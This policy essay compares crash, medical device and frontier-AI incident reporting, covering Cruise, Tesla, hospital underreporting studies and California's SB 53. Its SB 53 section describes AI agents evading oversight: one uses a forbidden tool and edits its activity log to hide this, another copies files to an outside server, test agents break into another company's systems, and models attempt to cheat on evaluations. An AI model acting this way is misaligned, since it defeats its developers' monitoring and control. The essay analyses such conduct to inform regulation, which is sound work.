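On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

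Cruise staff spoke to NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. The staff who met officials did not mention it. They planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it, but the law firm found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed.

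Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing. It filed the one-day report on time, and then the ten-day update that the order then required, but neither mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the footage and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California, saying that the company had misrepresented safety information.

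Cruise stopped all its driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. By the end of the year Cruise had dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

The fines came later and were small:

| Authority | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
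| NHTSA | $1.5 million | September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | November 2024 |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, but it cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the omission was probably only part of the reason.

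Cruise met its reporting deadline, so a faster one would not have helped. A second regulator, which could demand the video and take away Cruise's permits, exposed the omission. The case also weakens one of NHTSA's arguments for the 2025 amendment, that companies contact it promptly about notable crashes. Cruise contacted NHTSA within a day and still did not tell officials what had happened.

### Tesla's late reports

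In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed months after the crashes. The order generally required companies to report within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. Tesla had submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

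In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), listing 123 reports with potentially worrying delays. NHTSA also said it had received allegations of crashes that Tesla knew about from customers' claims but might not have reported, and asked for a list of them. In a revised letter in October, also titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA dropped that request and instead asked how Tesla handles such claims and why the company had not reported a particular crash that killed four people. Tesla's answers were due by 21 November 2025.

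Whether Tesla broke the rules depends on when it had notice of a crash, which also matters for frontier model reporting. If a faulty part stopped a car from sending its data, Tesla may not have known about the crash until much later. If the data had reached Tesla but nobody had looked at it, its defence is weaker, because the order defines notice as information received from "any internal or external source". NHTSA asked about both possibilities, including faults in the cars' communication modules and in the tools Tesla used to search its databases.

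The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as one series, Tesla would reach that limit once each report was about 41 days late. More than a year after opening the inquiry, the agency does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine, so it is still unclear whether the reports were unlawfully late and whether Tesla has now filed all the ones it missed.

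### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Tesla could find these crashes because its cars send it a lot of data. The technology for this, called telematics, varies widely between manufacturers. A manufacturer with good telematics may learn almost immediately that an air bag has deployed, while one without it may have to wait for a complaint from the owner, who may not mention that driver assistance was on.

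Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involving cars using BlueCruise. According to Consumer Reports, it learned of the first from a social media post after two weeks, and of the second after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it. The NTSB investigates crashes independently of NHTSA and can recommend changes but not order them. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed the collection system to send crash data. NTSB (2026) listed manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes as a safety issue and concluded that NHTSA's data was probably not comprehensive.

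The order thus disadvantages companies that monitor their cars closely, because they have more crashes to report. NHTSA also does not ask how many cars each company has on the road or how far they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. As with London's false alerts, the number of errors is hard to interpret without a suitable denominator.

Adding mileage would help, but it would not be enough. Suppose that two companies have the following records:

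| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes that met the reporting threshold | 200 | 40 |
| Share the company learns about | 95% | 30% |
| Crashes reported | 190 | 12 |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 19 | 12 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 20 | 40 |

Company A reports almost 16 times as many crashes as Company B. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap but still makes Company B look safer, even though Company B's cars crash twice as often. A fair comparison would also need to account for where the cars drive, since a robotaxi in a city centre meets far more pedestrians than a car using driver assistance on a motorway.

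The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of any crash that meets the order's reporting threshold. Consumer Reports proposed a less demanding change: requiring companies to look for crashes in any data they can already receive. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that its definition of notice was already broad and not limited to telematics. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because nobody had told Ford about the San Antonio crash, so its deadline had not started to run under even the broadest definition.

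### The industry's objection

Carmakers use the same uneven data to argue against the order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the US car industry, told NHTSA that crash counts without mileage are of limited use and unfit for statistical comparison. It also said the reporting workload keeps growing because about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year were available with a common form of Level 2 driver assistance. It asked NHTSA to stop collecting reports on Level 2 systems and, for self-driving systems, to count only crashes in which the system was on within five seconds of impact, instead of 30.

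NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319 under the previous version, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. The Alliance fairly objected that this estimate covers only the crashes companies report, although they must review every crash they hear about to see if it qualifies. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under a separate, older rule. If reviewing each took half an hour, companies would spend another 9,000 hours a year, bringing the total cost to about $3.6 million, or about 23 cents for each of the 15.7 million vehicles sold for the 2025 model year.

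The objection that crash counts mislead is correct when the counts are used to rank companies, and NHTSA gives the same warning on its website. But the agency describes the order as an early warning system for finding defects, which does not require a crash rate. If several cars fail in the same way, they may have a defect that their maker needs to fix, however far its other cars have driven. Requiring companies to report mileage would have addressed the Alliance's complaint more directly than ending Level 2 reports, but the Alliance did not recommend it.

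The Alliance also argued that NHTSA would still learn about Level 2 problems from customer complaints and from the older rule. However, reports under that rule arrive only quarterly, do not identify cars with Level 2 systems, and cover a death only if someone has alleged a defect. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, saying that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. The agency also plans to turn the order, which expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

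### From crash reports to recalls

Waymo's 2025 recall is a fairly complete example of reports leading to a fix. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymo robotaxis hitting objects or apparently breaking traffic laws. Some reports were filed under the order and others came from public sources. Waymo changed its software, and in May 2025 it formally recalled 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA closed the investigation that July.

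The order also provides a way to check whether the fix lasts. Waymo must report any crash in which its robotaxi was the only vehicle, even if the damage is below $1,000, so another collision with a gate should appear in the next month's reports. If NHTSA had applied the $1,000 threshold to every minor crash, as the Alliance wanted, many of these collisions could have gone unreported.

The investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility has taken longer. Reports under the order prompted it in October 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency was concerned that the system did not detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras, and so failed to warn the driver properly. This first stage took 17 months. A more detailed engineering analysis followed, covering about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according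 to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage by Electrek.

The nine crashes stood out because individual reports described similar conditions. Among 3.2 million cars, they would not have been noticeable in annual totals. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for internal documents about the cars' lack of radar and about a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes the case or seeks a recall. So far, the reports have led the agency to examine the problem closely but not to require a fix.

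Complaints from drivers can start the same process. NHTSA investigated Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move their cars around a car park by phone, and found about 100 crashes but no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Most caused damage too minor for a Level 2 crash to be reportable, so the agency relied on consumer complaints and data from Tesla. Tesla issued six software updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026), and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026. It cited the low number and severity of the crashes, which do not show that the updates worked.

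The order does not cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, its operator does not have to report it. In May 2026 NHTSA considered requiring reports of near misses but decided against it because of the extra work for companies.

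Waymo's robotaxis have also driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 to correct the software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix, and the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to a news item published alongside CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*. In Austin, much of the evidence about these near misses came from cameras the school district had put on its buses.

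## Medical reporting: measuring how many errors go unreported

Nobody knows how many reportable crashes never reach the US road safety regulator. Researchers know more about missing reports in medicine, because a patient's notes provide a second record of what went wrong. Studies that compare such records with the reports hospitals and doctors filed usually find that most events went unreported. Researchers have also measured how late device manufacturers report and begun to study what the US system records about AI.

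### Who has to report a faulty device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. The deadlines in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.

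| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | FDA | 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | Deaths, serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | Ten working days |
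| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Ten working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions, so AI errors that their staff notice can go unreported. If a radiologist notices that software has missed a tumour, the hospital need not tell anyone unless the mistake killed or seriously injured the patient. The manufacturer would have to report the malfunction but may never hear about it. Health workers don't often report problems voluntarily. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys in which about 45 per cent of health workers had come across harm involving a device, but only about 17 per cent had ever reported any.

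The FDA has long published device reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026 it launched a new platform for all the products it regulates, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the new platform to offer device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only the last decade (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). The change will help people who search the reports, but it will not reveal errors that nobody reported.

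### Checking hospital reports against patients' notes

The capture rate measures underreporting. If an independent check finds n events, and m of them also appear in the reports, the capture rate is m ÷ n. Virginia's survey of police departments was a weak check of this kind because it relied on the departments' own answers.

The US health department's inspector general had a much better one. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. A first screening picked out 420 cases with signs of possible harm. Doctors then read those records and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed the patient. The investigators described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting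 system contained it. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40:

40 ÷ 293 = about 14 per cent

All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so the problem was that staff left events out of it. Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than less serious harm. They had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, and the unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners.

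Hospital administrators thought that for 62 per cent of all the events, staff had probably not seen anything to report. There had been no obvious mistake, for example, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a type that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Some administrators worried that this pattern drew money towards preventing falls and away from harm that is harder to see. A fall happens at a particular moment, often with an obvious cause, while an infection develops over days and may have several causes. Many AI errors also develop gradually and may have several causes.

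The 14 per cent figure is an imperfect measure of error reporting because it is based on harmful events, some of which were unavoidable rather than caused by error. Hospitals also answered about two years later and may have lost or withheld some reports, so the true share reported may be higher.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals had definitely missed 49 per cent of harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16 per cent, which leaves 35 per cent that they had definitely captured.

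| | 2008 patients | 2018 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Known to have been investigated | 28 | 17 |
| Known to have led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The rise from 14 to 35 per cent is hard to interpret because the second study also counted "other surveillance systems". According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals had most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. Hospitals may therefore have become better at looking for harm without staff becoming any more willing to report it. The later figures for investigations and changes are minimums, because the inspector general had enough information on only 48 of the 94 captured events.

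Staff did not regard 46 per cent of the missed events as harm and could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Hospitals also define harm differently, so an event that one hospital would record might not count at another.

### From the hospital to the regulator

Hospitals may record an event in their own systems without reporting it to anyone outside. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 captured events and found that Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, but hospitals had reported only five. Of the eight events reportable to states, hospitals had reported one. Two of the other seven had contributed to a patient's death, though in one of those two cases staff could not say whether they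 had reported it.

This check began with events the hospitals already knew about, so one in three overstates the share of reportable events that they reported. If the missed events were reportable as often as the captured ones, about 42 of the 266 events were reportable, and hospitals reported about 12 per cent of them. Among the 2008 patients, hospitals had reported three of 35 reportable events, or about 9 per cent. These numbers are small and the 12 per cent figure is only an estimate, but they suggest that hospitals learned to detect much more harm without reporting much more of it to regulators.

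Some hospitals had misunderstood the criteria. One thought a patient had arrived with an infection that actually developed more than three days after admission. Nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that caused major injury and put a Medicare resident in hospital, according to the list of studies in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for those omissions, because such falls are easy to notice.

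The inspector general recommended that Medicare make its hospital inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm and prevent it from recurring. Medicare's administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and its status since November 2025 has been "Closed Unimplemented".

### Unreported drug reactions

Drug safety has the longest record of such comparisons. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to national systems, mostly voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had checked those reports against more intensive searches for reactions. Across the studies' 43 estimates, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent. A later summary of the review, in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, gives a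 median of 85 per cent for studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, so severity increased reporting only a little.

One report could easily represent six reactions or 50, because the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent unreported. People sometimes use the median, 94 per cent, to estimate total reactions from the number reported, which would make each report represent about 17 reactions.

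The share of cases reported varies widely, even for similar illnesses. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national system had received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 cases. At one Australian centre, staff had reported about 72 per cent of severe skin reactions among 81 patients. A reporting rate measured in one place is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. A regulator that wants to know how many AI errors go unreported will have to measure this repeatedly.

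### Device reports that arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how long manufacturers took to report adverse events to the FDA. For 4.4 million reports received between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

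| Time from notice to report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 15.5% |

BMJ Group announced in its press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That number combines about 600,000 late reports with 685,000 that had missing or invalid dates, some of which may have arrived on time. Even so, 16 per cent of the reports with usable dates were late, and the late reports included 1,004 deaths.

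Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which had among the most, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD had held the information for some time without recognising it as reportable, much as Tesla may have done with its crash data. It also means that a burst of late reports can be a sign that an inspection worked, and that a company that never searched its old records would look more punctual than BD.

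The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported, and it relied on the dates they supplied. The researchers recommended that the FDA require manufacturers to give the notification date, send warning letters and perhaps publish a list of companies with many late reports. In one serious case of delay, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down, and journalists found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before notifying the FDA.

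### Estimating the errors on neither list

A capture rate needs a thorough independent check, but no check finds everything. If two separate lists of events exist, their overlap can provide an estimate of the total, including events on neither list. Let n1 and n2 be the number of events on each list, m the number on both and N the unknown total. If the second list is equally likely to contain any event, whether or not the first list has it, then it should contain the same share of the first list's events as of all events:

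m / n1 = n2 / N

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a hospital uses software to read chest scans. In a year, staff report 60 errors, a review of patients' notes finds 100, and 20 errors are on both lists.

N = 60 × 100 / 20 = 300

The two lists contain 140 different errors, so an estimated 160 more are on neither. The capture rate for staff reports is 20 per cent.

Now suppose the software also missed 700 small abnormalities in patients who never had another scan. Staff did not notice them, and the patients' notes do not mention them. The true total is 1,000, but n1, n2 and m have not changed, so the formula still gives 300, and nothing in the data would reveal the undercount.

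The estimate is also too low if both lists tend to contain the same kinds of error. For example, if there are 100 serious errors and 900 minor ones, and two sources each find 80 per cent of the serious errors but only 10 per cent of the minor ones, each list will contain about 170 errors, with about 73 in common. The formula then gives 396 instead of 1,000. Separate calculations for serious and minor errors would give the right answer, 100 plus 900. But this requires knowing what makes an error easier to find, and it still misses errors that neither source could ever detect. Clerical problems can make the estimate too high, because failing to recognise the same event on both lists makes m too small.

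Data on AI-enabled medical devices allow a real test of the formula. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 14 were in MAUDE, 15 were in the European notices and eight were in both. Someone who had only those two sources would estimate

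14 × 15 / 8 = about 26 recalled devices.

The two sources together contained 21 of the recalled devices. The formula implied that about five were missing, but 22 were, so the estimate is 17 too low. Widely sold devices are probably more likely to appear in both sources, and a device not sold in Europe cannot appear in a European notice. A developer's incident reports and its users' complaints could easily overlap in the same way, which would lead to an underestimate of unreported AI failures.

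### What MAUDE contains about AI

Only 52 of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied had any report in MAUDE. Medical software that works without dedicated hardware barely appears there. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 215 reports about such software from 2015 to 2019, among 5.1 million for all devices, or about one in 24,000.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the AI reports. It linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63 per cent. The article also attributes more than 98 per cent of the reports to fewer than five devices, which is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the four most reported product types account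 for 82 per cent. The reports are heavily concentrated by either figure.

As with car crashes, these counts cannot be used to rank products, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports also contain too little information to investigate. All 943 omitted the location of the event, and 32 per cent omitted the date, compared with 22 per cent of reports for medical devices generally. Manufacturers sometimes asked the user for more information and got no answer.

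A deeper problem is that the form was designed for hardware. Reporters use it to classify an event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91 per cent of the AI reports were malfunctions. These categories suit a cracked implant but work less well for software that estimates probabilities. In an example from Babic and colleagues, software gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. An accurate system would be wrong about one such patient in five, so this case alone is no evidence of a fault. If the software gives 80 per cent to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, but no single patient's case would show that.

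Bias raises the same difficulty. The researchers describe a hypothetical skin cancer tool that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it gives more false alarms for paler patients. Each false alarm looks like an ordinary mistake until someone compares patients with different skin tones. Performance can also drift when the patients change, for instance if a hospital takes a tool tested on general admissions and uses it in intensive care. The decline is gradual, so there is no single event to report.

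Sometimes doctors notice that a tool is useless and ignore it. They have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has no incident to report.

The reports that do exist can also make a device seem more harmful than it was. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose monitor, but the reports did not connect either death to the device. In another case, a heart analysis product wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury and then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Separating software errors from human ones will matter for any AI reporting system, since people usually act on the output. In the study by Ren and colleagues, the problems most often associated with recalled devices concerned how people used the devices.

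Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates when they significantly change the training data or the conditions in which people use the device, and that they check performance across patient groups. This would catch some problems that no incident report could describe, but not changes the manufacturer doesn't know about, such as a shift in one hospital's patients. To detect those, somebody has to compare the software's outputs with what later happened to the patients. An editorial published with the study of late reports similarly called for active surveillance of all devices, based on data from routine care.

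### Confidential reports and compulsory ones

People may also stay silent because they fear punishment. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System tries to remove that fear. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. NASA staff remove identifying details, look for hazards and pass on warnings. The aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to punish the person who wrote it, and it may waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

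A pilot with that protection can admit to being tired or misreading an instruction, admissions that a company lawyer would probably remove from a compulsory report. The system also collects near misses, which the road safety regulator decided not to require from car companies. But volunteers choose what to report, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report. Once NASA has removed the names, outsiders can't check an account or find out whether the same airline keeps making the same mistake.

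American hospitals can similarly send reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse reports from many hospitals and recommend improvements. A 2005 law keeps this information confidential, so HHS OIG had to leave these reports out when it counted how often hospitals had voluntarily told outside organisations about harm. It found seven voluntary reports among 79 events, and the real number could be much higher. Confidentiality may well encourage reporting, but here it also prevented government investigators from measuring whether it did.

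Compulsory reporting lets a regulator name the company, demand more information and order a fix. But it misses events that staff do not recognise as reportable, and often the candid explanation of why something went wrong. Aviation has confidential reporting and separately requires airlines to notify investigators of accidents. The same division could work for AI, with compulsory reports for serious harm and confidential ones for near misses.

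Neither kind necessarily reaches the person who was harmed. According to TechTarget, hospitals in the 2025 study had told patients about only around a third of the harm events.

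## Frontier model reporting rules in the United States and the European Union

The first American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly don't require developers to report failures that harm nobody. Medical device manufacturers in the United States, by contrast, must report some harmless malfunctions. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but three of the four kinds qualify only after harm has occurred. The European Union also generally requires reports only after harm, but its threshold is far lower. US federal guidance issued in October 2026 covers harmless failures and near misses, but it is voluntary.

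### Who has to report in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can pass the threshold by further training a model it already has.

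A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly sending the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue.

California's reporting requirement does not apply to deployers. A bank or hospital that uses a frontier model and sees it fail badly does not have to tell the state, or even the developer. It can use the reporting channel that the law opens to the public, but California's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the system, "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public.

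### Three kinds of incident that require harm

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
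3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below.

The second kind has the highest threshold. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A state government would probably learn of most such events without a required report.

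The other two kinds of incident require only one injury, but they can still exclude very serious failures. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft. If the thief uses the model to injure someone six months later, the theft becomes reportable, but by then the developer may be unable to connect the injury to the stolen copy. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone would also fall below the threshold, unless it met the conditions on deception. The law does not define "loss of control", so developers also have to decide for themselves what counts.

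According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the reporting system is meant to track and address "severe or high-risk events". The definition covers severe events reasonably well, but it covers merely high-risk events almost entirely through the fourth kind of incident.

### The conditions on deception

The fourth kind requires no harm. It covers events in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

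Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its own software. The agent uses a tool it was told to avoid, then edits the activity log to remove the evidence. This is probably deception, it is aimed at the developer's monitoring, and nobody was testing for it. The developer still has to decide whether the altered log shows a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One engineer could reasonably argue that a model willing to hide its actions makes every other safeguard less reliable. Another could argue that the agent was trying to finish a routine task and posed no danger to anyone.

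An agent might instead find an unlocked internet connection and copy files to an outside server, leaving a full record in the log. This may be more dangerous, but the developer might have nothing to report because the agent has not obviously deceived anyone.

The exception for evaluations is also hard to apply. Developers deliberately test whether models will deceive them, and it would make little sense to report every deception those tests elicit. But an evaluation designed to elicit one behaviour can produce another. If a model unexpectedly lies to its supervisors during a test of hacking skill, the lie seems to fall outside the exception, because the test was designed to elicit hacking. A developer could argue that the exception still applies because the test's designers should have expected some lying too.

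In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied these conditions to a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. They thought the catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet, since most improvements in a model's abilities somewhat increase the possible consequences of its actions.

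Several doubtful conditions together make a report much less likely than any one of them would. If a developer's lawyer thinks that each of three conditions is 70 per cent likely to apply, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them apply is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = about 34 per cent.

A cautious company might report anyway. A company worried about publicity or lawsuits would have a respectable argument for staying silent.

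Some kind of filter on reports is reasonable. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena note, and a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm the state. But California's filter depends on facts that the developer may not have when it must decide whether to report. Often only an investigation can establish whether a model was really deceptive or showed a new level of danger, and the report is supposed to come before the investigation.

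### Deadlines and what a report contains

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. For the first kind of incident, discovering a theft of weights does not start the 15 days, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. For example, a model that has escaped its developer's control and might kill someone tomorrow does not meet the third definition until it has injured somebody. Until then, SB 53 does not require an urgent warning unless the model has also met the conditions on deception, although other laws might require one.

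The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The law does not expressly require the developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a recurrence. Developers "may" file an amended report if they learn more. The US road safety regulator used to require an update within ten days of a serious crash, but Cruise's update still omitted that its car had dragged a woman.

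*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, describes how to handle incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It adds that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Because the reporting form has four fields, much of that information depends on what the company is willing to volunteer.

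### Who can read the reports, and what happens to a developer that doesn't file

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or an injured person cannot obtain one through a public records request. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but they are not required to. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

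From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated" information on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report should show whether developers reported anything at all in 2026, which nobody outside government can currently tell. It may show little else, because the office may have to remove most of the detail. There are few frontier developers, and an account of one or two incidents could easily identify the company. Massachusetts, by contrast, publishes a row of data for every police face search.

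SB 53 gives the state a second source of reports by protecting certain employees of frontier developers who report dangers. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymised information about these reports. Comparing them with the developers' own reports could reveal events that developers never disclosed, just as medical researchers used a similar comparison to discover how much hospitals had missed. Only officials with access to both sets of confidential reports could do this, and they would have to be willing.

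Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalties also cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

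### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. This is simpler for developers, who can apply one test in all three states, but an event that falls outside California's definition also falls outside the other two.

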